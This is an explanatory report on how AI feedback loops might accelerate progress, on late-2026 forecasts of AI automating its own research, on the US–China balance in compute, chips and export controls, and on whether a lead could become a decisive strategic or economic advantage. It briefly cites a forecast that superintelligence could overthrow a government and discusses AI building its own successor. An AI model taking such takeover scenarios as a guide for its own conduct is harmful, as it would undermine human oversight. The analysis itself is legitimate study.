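Automation could be uneven across sectors. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors, and output tends to infinity within six years. In practice, this would mean extremely fast growth up to some limit not included in the model.

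The result depends most on the assumption that the tasks people still do never become a bottleneck. Each task keeps a fixed weight, however unevenly work grows across tasks. Suppose AI takes over 5 per cent of the tasks in a field that uses only labour, and AI labour then becomes a million times as plentiful. In the model, output roughly doubles, because 1,000,000^0.05 is about 2. Under Amdahl's law, output would rise by only about 5 per cent, because the other 95 per cent of the work would take as long as before.

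Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important. They cite recent work by Charles Jones, who proposed the 1995 equation for research, and Christopher Tonetti. In that work, each additional AI worker contributes less and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI could take over new tasks quickly enough to make up for this. That is possible, but the outcome would then depend mainly on the speed of automation, which the six-year simulation doesn't predict. The simulation also starts by assuming that AI does all software research, which no laboratory has achieved.

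Chips matter a great deal in the model because past chip research has produced such large gains. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring explosive growth closer as automating a task in the production of final goods. This advantage will shrink if designers run out of gains like the switch to lower-precision numbers. If the loops are only just strong enough to cause an explosion, it could take many decades. The model is therefore stronger evidence that modest automation of chip research could matter a lot than it is for any specific forecast of what will happen within six years.

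### Why the slower loops look stronger

Forethought distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion by which loops they need. A *software* explosion needs only better algorithms and data. An *AI-technology* explosion also needs AI to improve chips, and a *full-stack* explosion needs AI and robots to build the chips and factories as well. The percentages are rough guesses from March 2025 and leave out regulation, war and other human causes of delay.

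| Loop | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Explosion that adds this loop to the ones above | Chance that this explosion accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50 per cent | Software | 50 per cent |
| Chip technology | 65 per cent | AI-technology | 75 per cent |
| Chip production | 80 per cent | Full-stack | 90 per cent |

The loops with the longest delays have the best odds, because a loop's strength depends on how much each round adds, not how long it takes. Forethought measures that strength by r, the number of times progress doubles for each doubling of research. For software, it cites a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so r could easily be above or below one.

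Chips have a much stronger record. Between 1971 and 2011, according to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold. That is about 20 doublings of computing power for about four of investment, or roughly five for each one. Forethought also starts from 5, but reduces it to 3 because it assumes that human thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs to hardware research and that AI would replace only that part. It then doubles the figure to 6 because better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more of them. Finally, it lowers the estimate to 4 because easy improvements run out, and somewhat further because the current technology is approaching physical limits.

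The doubling to 6 is the most doubtful step, but without it, r would still be about 2 after the same reduction for easy improvements. A larger uncertainty is that the record comes from a period when transistors kept shrinking, so it may not be a good guide to one in which they hardly shrink.

For chip production, r starts at 1 because twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce materials could lower it, though new methods have more than made up for such shortages in the past.

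Forethought combines loops by adding their r values. This is a special case of the network model in which better software and better chips are equally useful because their only effect is to let more AI researchers work. If r is 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips, each loop would fade on its own, but their total of 1.1 is enough for acceleration.

Forethought's estimate of 75 per cent for the software and chip-technology loops together is lower than one might expect. If the two loops were independent, the chance that at least one of them accelerated alone would already be 82.5 per cent. But the loops could all fail for the same reason. For example, smarter AI might not help much with research because experiments and equipment limit its speed.

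The loops also differ in how far they could go. Forethought estimates that better software could increase effective compute about a trillion-fold before it reaches physical limits. Recent advances the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took roughly a thousandfold increase, so software could provide about four more. But Forethought assumes that the first AI as capable as a top human would take 100,000 times as much compute to train as a person uses to learn, so matching human efficiency would provide only a 100,000-fold gain. The remaining factor of ten million would require methods far more efficient than the brain's, and nobody knows whether they exist.

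Forethought considers three scenarios plausible. In the *gradual* one, software and chip design together are too weak to speed up progress by themselves, so it starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates as robots build more factories. In the *bumpy* one, software improves a thousandfold very quickly, then slows until the other loops take over. During that pause, people could reasonably conclude that the explosion was over. In the *rapid* one, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips before progress has slowed.

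### Which AI would start which loop?

*Assistants* already feed the algorithm and data loops by writing code and running experiments, and their sales help to pay for chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 455* (2026) that such systems may not need brilliant ideas to go much further, because most progress in AI comes from making a working system larger, finding what breaks and repairing it. Rare inventions such as the transformer matter more, but AI could still advance without them, though more slowly.

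AI was still well behind good human researchers on PostTrainBench, one relevant test that Clark describes. In this test, AI agents fine-tune small open-weight models to do better on various tasks. In April 2026, the best agents' versions scored 25 to 28 per cent, while the versions made by the models' own developers scored 51 per cent.

To run the software loop fully, AI would have to replace researchers in laboratories such as OpenAI's. 80,000 Hours estimates that existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of mid-level engineers, whereas fewer than 10,000 people work on the most advanced AI. It also cites a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson that full automation would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and might compress as many as ten. The AI researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments.

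The chip-technology loop needs AI that can replace researchers at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Forethought expects this to take longer because the work is more varied, experts pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices, and many experiments are physical. AI laboratories can record how their own staff work, but they don't have the same access to a chip factory.

Chip production requires robots that can do a very wide range of ordinary jobs, from mining to repairing machines, but they don't need to be superhuman. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if companies converted them. Building that many robots may therefore be easier than developing one that can do the work.

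Superhuman systems could strengthen every loop by choosing better experiments and finding ways to shorten the delays, but each loop can start without them. The loops can also start at different times. For example, an AI that surpassed every human programmer could run the software loop while people still did nearly all the work in chip factories.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The most direct evidence that AI has changed the pace of progress comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. METR also saw no bottleneck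 that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. The finding covers only one company, so it doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's report in October that its own research had not sped up significantly.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration is compounding, because AI could double the pace by taking over part of the work, and the pace could then stay at that level.

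The METR assessment has already changed some forecasts. Even the most aggressive version of a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as METR's figures imply for November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain that the group now expects AI to surpass the best teams of human AI researchers during 2027. They were right to take such a surprise seriously, but they name METR's assessment as the biggest single reason for the change, so any error in it would carry over into their forecast.

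Other forecasts differ in both the outcomes they predict and the probabilities they give. METR (2025) surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting general events. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, covers a forecast by Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

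| Forecaster | Date | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's superforecasters | August 2025 | Progress triples in pace for two years, before 2029 | 8 per cent (median) |
| METR's experts | August 2025 | The same | 20 per cent (median) |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI can build its own successor without people, by the end of 2028 | At least 60 per cent |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work, before 2028 | 35 to 65 per cent |
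| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion makes AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | About 20 per cent |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | The same | More than 50 per cent |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence could overthrow the government, within a year | 1 in 3 |

METR defined the event as effective compute growing as much in two years as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. When the panel members imagined that AI had outperformed people on month-long research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent and the experts' to 20.5 per cent. So the two groups' disagreement about the pace of progress was mainly about whether AI would become that capable. Even when they assumed that progress had tripled in pace, they disagreed strongly about whether this would have extreme effects on society, such as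 global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The medians are fragile because the panel had only 18 people, whose answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts also predate the large gains of 2026.

Clark's forecast is about what AI will be able to do and doesn't require progress to accelerate. He puts the chance at 30 per cent by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. His higher figure, 60 per cent by the end of 2028, is easier to reconcile with Erdil's than it looks. If there is a 60 per cent chance that AI automates its own research by then, and a 50 per cent chance that software progress then accelerates by itself, the chance of both is 30 per cent. Some of those accelerations would start too late to produce AI better than every expert before 2029.

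Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about the software loop. In the discussion with Patel, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that, within three years, AI would learn to use a fixed pool of chips so much more efficiently that it made ten years of progress in about six months. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate its own research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040. Their disagreement fits a wider division, described by 80,000 Hours, between people who expect software to cause an explosion within 3 to 12 months and those, often economists, who expect chips and robots to speed up progress over 5 to 20 years.

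Many of these forecasts assume that nobody slows down on purpose, but Anthropic has begun to do so on a small scale. In late November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as combining a plan for legislation with steps the company had already taken on its own. In it he announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the delayed training run can begin with better methods. The 14-day wait would lengthen a three-month training cycle by about 15 per cent if all research had to stop,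 but researchers can keep using the previous model.

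## Which countries hold the inputs, and how large is the leader's gap?

The feedback loops need computing power, chip factories, skilled people and data. The United States has most of the computing power and the best models, but it depends on other countries for much of the chipmaking process. China has far less computing power, yet its best models are only months behind.

### Computing power by country

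Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and 18 per cent in the rest of the world. It combines estimates of the chips China makes for itself with customs records, the best recent source. These records show roughly where chips go because almost every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new computing power was 78 per cent, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Yam News. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

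Other methods give different shares.

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power added since 2022, by location | October 2026 | 72 per cent | About 10 per cent |
| Known AI clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Leading AI chips, by owner | End of 2025 | At least 71 per cent (five companies) | Just over 5 per cent |

The fall from 15 to 10 per cent is weak evidence of China's progress, because the two figures come from different methods. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the cluster data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds, because China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. The ownership data are better evidence of a trend, and Epoch AI finds in them that China's share has fallen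 over time.

Smuggling is one reason China's computing power is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

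Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, and nobody has published how many. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. If China holds 10 per cent of that total, or 2 million, the low estimate would add a third to the computing power its companies can use. The high estimate, which is an upper limit rather than a likely value, would multiply it by more than five.

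The usual ratios of computing power between countries are a better guide to where the chips are than to who uses them. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts US computing power at about seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. The gap is even larger between single sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

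Electricity could erode the American lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that American projects still move faster than those in most other countries, but that grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly hold them back. China is short of chips for now, but Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls energy the main constraint on new data centres everywhere else.

### Who makes the chips?

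No country makes advanced AI chips alone.

| Step | Where the leading suppliers are | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Nvidia, Google, AMD |
| Design software | United States, with one German owner | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens |
| Machines that print circuits | Netherlands | ASML |
| Other machines, wafers and chemicals | Japan and the United States | Tokyo Electron, Shin-Etsu, Applied Materials |
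| Manufacture and packaging | Taiwan | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung |
| Rare earths | China | |

Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's annual AI index (2026). American control over the chain therefore depends partly on allies' cooperation. If TSMC's factories stopped, the American chip-design loop would stop too.

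A break in supplies from Taiwan would also hurt China. Epoch AI modelled such a break, along with a wider separation of the Chinese and US economies, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

China has its own leverage at the start of the chain. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that China has some 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and that more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China. That share is small, but the lack of a single material can stop a factory. Magnets and batteries matter more for the chip-production loop, which needs very large numbers of robots, and China dominates the supply of both. Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to making nearly everything in the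 chain alone.

### China's own chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million. Each Nvidia chip is also several times as powerful, so the totals are 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and only 6 per cent at the end of the estimate most favourable to Huawei.

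The first obstacle is manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's new chips, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Huawei's strongest chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which is four years older.

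Memory is the tighter limit. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half use a slower type, and the rest depend on smuggled memory or on stockpiled Samsung memory, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this year. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Raw arithmetic speed somewhat understates Huawei's capability. If Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it moves data to and from memory about as fast per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model generates answers. Huawei also connects 384 chips into one fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But Huawei's software is less mature and wastes more of each chip's capacity.

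Chinese companies can evidently train large models on such hardware. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Ryan Cunningham examines this claim, among others, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. But supplying a whole industry with chips for experiments, training and serving customers is much harder than completing one large training run.

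Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The forecast assumes that China will not have its own version of ASML's best chipmaking machines before then. Huawei hopes to get around its manufacturing limits by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip of that kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. Looser export controls could ease China's chip shortage sooner, since imports could grow much faster than Huawei's production.

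### Researchers, users and data

Developing good training methods takes skilled researchers and experiments, and a shortage of chips and money limits both. Wang argues that American laboratories attract many talented researchers, including Chinese ones, because they offer higher pay, more computing power and better colleagues. American companies also have more money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute.

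Access to verifiers is more equal in some fields than in others. Anyone can run a proof checker or the tests of a public software project, so both countries can run the data loop in mathematics and programming. But expert-written problems and realistic practice environments cost money, and the American companies have more of it.

Users are another source of data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send any data back to the developer, so China's practice of giving models away attracts users but doesn't necessarily provide their data. China may do better with data from the physical world. Its government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration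 of the economy by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Rhodium Group finds these targets vague, but Chinese factories could still become a very good place to train robots.

### How many months behind?

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a fair proxy for comparing China with the United States as long as the best open-weight model is Chinese, as it was in December 2026. That month, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ahead of all other open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The proxy can overstate China's lag because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

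The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares the US and China directly, using tests in five fields. Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Bloomberg Intelligence compares scores, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, also compares scores.

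| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| *How far behind are open models?* | The same, on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | The same, on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Wang | Leading laboratories, November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |
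| Bloomberg Intelligence | Test performance, June 2026 | 6 per cent |
| China Daily | Test performance, October 2026 | About 3 per cent |

The difference between public and private tests is probably the most informative. Questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, so the private tests are likely more accurate. The CAISI figure is consistent with them, but it covers one model from April, and stronger Chinese models have come out since. CAISI has also published a preliminary evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its result for hacking ability is especially uncertain because it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

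Percentage gaps are harder to interpret. If one model scores 95 on a test and another scores 90, the gap is about 5 per cent, but the weaker model fails twice as many questions. As both approach full marks, the percentage gap shrinks even if the difference on harder work does not. The record low gap reported by Bloomberg Intelligence still reflects a real advance, since GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, reached the top of a ranking for agentic coding.

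The gap is clearly smaller than in 2023. That year Meta's Llama 2, then a leading open-weight model, scored 39.9 on a combined measure by SemiAnalysis, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open-weight models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, about 16 months after its release. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. The first model to catch up was American and the second was Chinese, so China's own progress was steeper than the open-weight record alone suggests.

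The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and there is no clear sign that it has narrowed further. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in an earlier edition of its comparison and four months for 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence and China Daily report that the gap has narrowed since the spring, but they measure it in percentages rather than months.

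A lag of the same length also now equals a larger gap in index points. At the older pace of 6 points a year, a four-month lag equalled 2 points, and at the recent pace of 14 it equals almost 5. The measured gap is larger still, at 8 points, perhaps because new American models have brought big jumps in the index.

All these comparisons leave out models that only their makers can use. Anthropic's researchers were already working with Mythos Preview in March 2026, when the public could not, and OpenAI produced its hundreds of mathematical manuscripts with an unreleased model. Such models matter most for the algorithm loop, because a laboratory's best system can speed up its research before anyone outside has tested it. If an American company used a model for three months before release and a Chinese company for one, a public gap of six months would be a true gap of eight. Chinese companies also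 have unreleased models, so the correction could be smaller, but a laboratory that delays releases for safety reasons will look further behind than it is.

### Export controls

The United States restricted China's access to chipmaking equipment as early as 2019 and to advanced AI chips from 2022, and tightened the rules in each of the next three years, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. In January 2025 the Biden administration also capped exports of computing power to most other countries, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule.

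The equipment controls have probably had the more lasting effect, because they limit what China can make for itself. The think tank IFP wants to extend them to all immersion lithography machines, the older type that SMIC relies on.

Policy on finished chips has been less consistent. The United States decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has the same raw speed as the H100 but more memory. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that this helps Chinese companies make up for their lack of computing power in the short term. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would more than double China's current stock of roughly two million H100-equivalents. Actual sales may be much lower, partly because China restricts some purchases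 of American chips to protect its own industry.

As of April 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips in foreign data centres legally. The newest rule, in force since 19 November, requires an American licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

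Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the report is right, Moonshot relies on rented chips for much of its work, which suggests that the standard figures for computing power in China leave out an important source.

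Slower releases would widen the gap even if each new model were as close to the leaders at release as before. Suppose a model is four months behind the leaders on the day it comes out. With six months between releases, the company is ten months behind just before the next one, and seven on average. With a year between releases, those figures become 16 and 10. China as a whole would lose less, because other companies release models in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, which is about the gap already found in the private tests.

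### Europe and other countries

Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the best, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). Few of the top researchers work there, electricity costs far more than in the United States, and European start-ups receive little of the world's AI investment. Europe has perhaps half as much computing power as China, but its lag is not much longer. A country can apparently stay within a year of the leaders with a small share of the world's chips, but this doesn't show that it could overtake them.

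ASML gives Europe leverage over the chip-production loop, and neither superpower can replace the company soon. Negele and colleagues still judge that Europe's main levers give it limited influence. Germany, France and Japan were long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that by May 2025 they played only marginal roles in AI clusters.

The Gulf states offer capital and sites for data centres, though Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt their investment. Taiwan and South Korea matter for their manufacturing. Rhodium Group counts them in a bloc with the United States, Japan, the European Union and several others, which together have nearly all of the world's advanced chipmaking. But the bloc's members do not all take the same position towards China, and the United States could not replace the others quickly.

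## Could the loops turn a country's lead into a lasting one?

American AI models are some months ahead of Chinese ones. If the feedback loops speed up progress, a lead of the same length will put the leader further ahead, because it will improve more in that time. Suppose a leader and a follower improve their algorithms along the same path, with the follower six months behind. The leader is then ahead by half a year's growth factor, which is the square root of a full year's.

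| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gap from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 30 times | 5.5 times |

Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so if efficiency growth rose from threefold to thirtyfold, the gap would widen from less than 4 points to 11. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could become large differences in power.

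But the follower still reaches every level six months after the leader. If the easy gains run out and growth falls back to threefold a year, the gap returns to 1.7-fold six months after the leader slows down. Faster progress therefore widens the gap but does not make it last.

A lead can last if being ahead helps the leader more than it helps the follower, so that a six-month lead grows to a year and then two. It can also last if the leader uses it to gain something the follower can't win back by catching up, such as military control or scarce resources.

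### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage". An actor has one if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to the definition quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. According to a reader's 2020 summary of the book, Bostrom thought a lead of a few months in building strong superintelligence could be enough, because the leader could use those months to stop its rivals.

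Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that more gradual progress could have the same result. The essay assumes that AI development will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many competing projects, but run 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, a 30-year lead would often have been overwhelming. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30 per cent or more.

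The argument requires the leader to keep its discoveries secret for that long. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up far more than leaks and spying, which depend on people. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still made its first bomb four years after the United States did.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew part of this argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival finds 100 new ones a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If research becomes ten times faster for everyone, the rival needs about five weeks to find 100 ideas, and the leader must hold 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

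If all the leader's ideas are its own, its stock of secrets can grow that quickly while its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. But if nine tenths of the leader's progress comes from public research, the rival benefits from that research too, and the lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up.

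The correction weakens the case that a small project could gain a decisive advantage more than the case that a superpower could. Kokotajlo still thought a company would probably gain one if it was doing 30 per cent of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Paul Christiano, whom sceptics often cite, agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated.

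Nuclear weapons make such a victory much harder. Experts interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez point out that no country can test a first strike on its actual target, so it can't be nearly certain of success. If a rival had 400 warheads, a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would still leave 20, so attacking would be an enormous gamble.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might instead become dominant through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio between them doesn't change. After AGI, however, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce still more output. Larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones. In Davidson's simplest version, the growth rate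 is proportional to output:

output after t years = Y ÷ (1 − k × Y × t)

Y is the starting output, and k determines how fast output grows. The table uses invented starting outputs of 60 and 40, with initial growth of 6 and 4 per cent a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 per cent |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69 per cent |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86 per cent |
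| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93 per cent |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98 per cent |

The formula tends to infinity soon afterwards, so a real economy would have to depart from it at some point. The follower is also on the same curve as the leader, a little over eight years behind, and reaches 60 in year 8 and 150 in year 18. As with the two cars, the lead in time is fixed, so the follower would catch up about eight years after the leader reached the limits of technology.

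Davidson accepts that the lead could be temporary for this reason, but suggests that the leading country could make it permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that took control of most of the rest would keep its advantage even after others matched its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim nearly all of those resources or only about 60 per cent.

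On Earth, trade among the other countries could keep the leader from pulling ahead for good. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded with one another, their bloc would be three times as large and would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its allies. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since the leader would have to recreate ASML's machines, for example. But if output was doubling every year or faster, the leader might soon recover from even a threefold drop.

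Davidson finds the spread of technology a more serious objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Their AI might teach workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely way to do this is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on chips.

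A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI did the research, because no people would know them. That could protect a laboratory's methods, but it would not stop a company from selling robots or helping a foreign factory build them.

History offers some support to both sides. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home by law. Yet its income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. Technology can reach a few capable rivals quickly and most other countries very slowly. China is one of the capable rivals, since its models are only months behind the best.

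### RAND's model

Sceptics doubt that one project could out-innovate the rest of the world, and expect trade, theft and coalitions of rivals to wear down any lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models a lead that can either fade or reinforce itself. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. This advantage doesn't require or guarantee military dominance.

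The model tracks three gaps between a leading and a following bloc. T is the gap in technology, or how capable their AI is. D is the gap in deployment, or how widely they want to use it. H is the gap in the hardware that runs it. Each is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means they are equal, 0.7 is a twofold lead and 4.6 is a hundredfold lead. After an initial head start fades, the gaps change each year as follows:

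change in T = s × T + b × (D or H, whichever is smaller)

change in D = q × T − d × D − p × (D − H, if D is larger)

change in H = m × income gap − w × H

Better AI encourages wider use (q), which produces experience that improves the AI (b). Deployment also raises income, which pays for more hardware (m), and hardware limits how much AI a bloc can use (p). The gaps in deployment and hardware tend to close by themselves (d and w). The technology gap also closes by itself if s is negative, but widens by itself if s is positive, as in an intelligence explosion.

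If investment responds quickly, the income gap is T + D when hardware is plentiful and T + H when it is scarce. In a slower version, factories and other capital take years to adjust, which delays the gap's growth. But when hardware is abundant, whether T and D grow does not depend on plentiful capital.

| Number | What it measures | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| s | How fast the technology gap feeds itself (positive) or closes (negative) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
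| b | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| q | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
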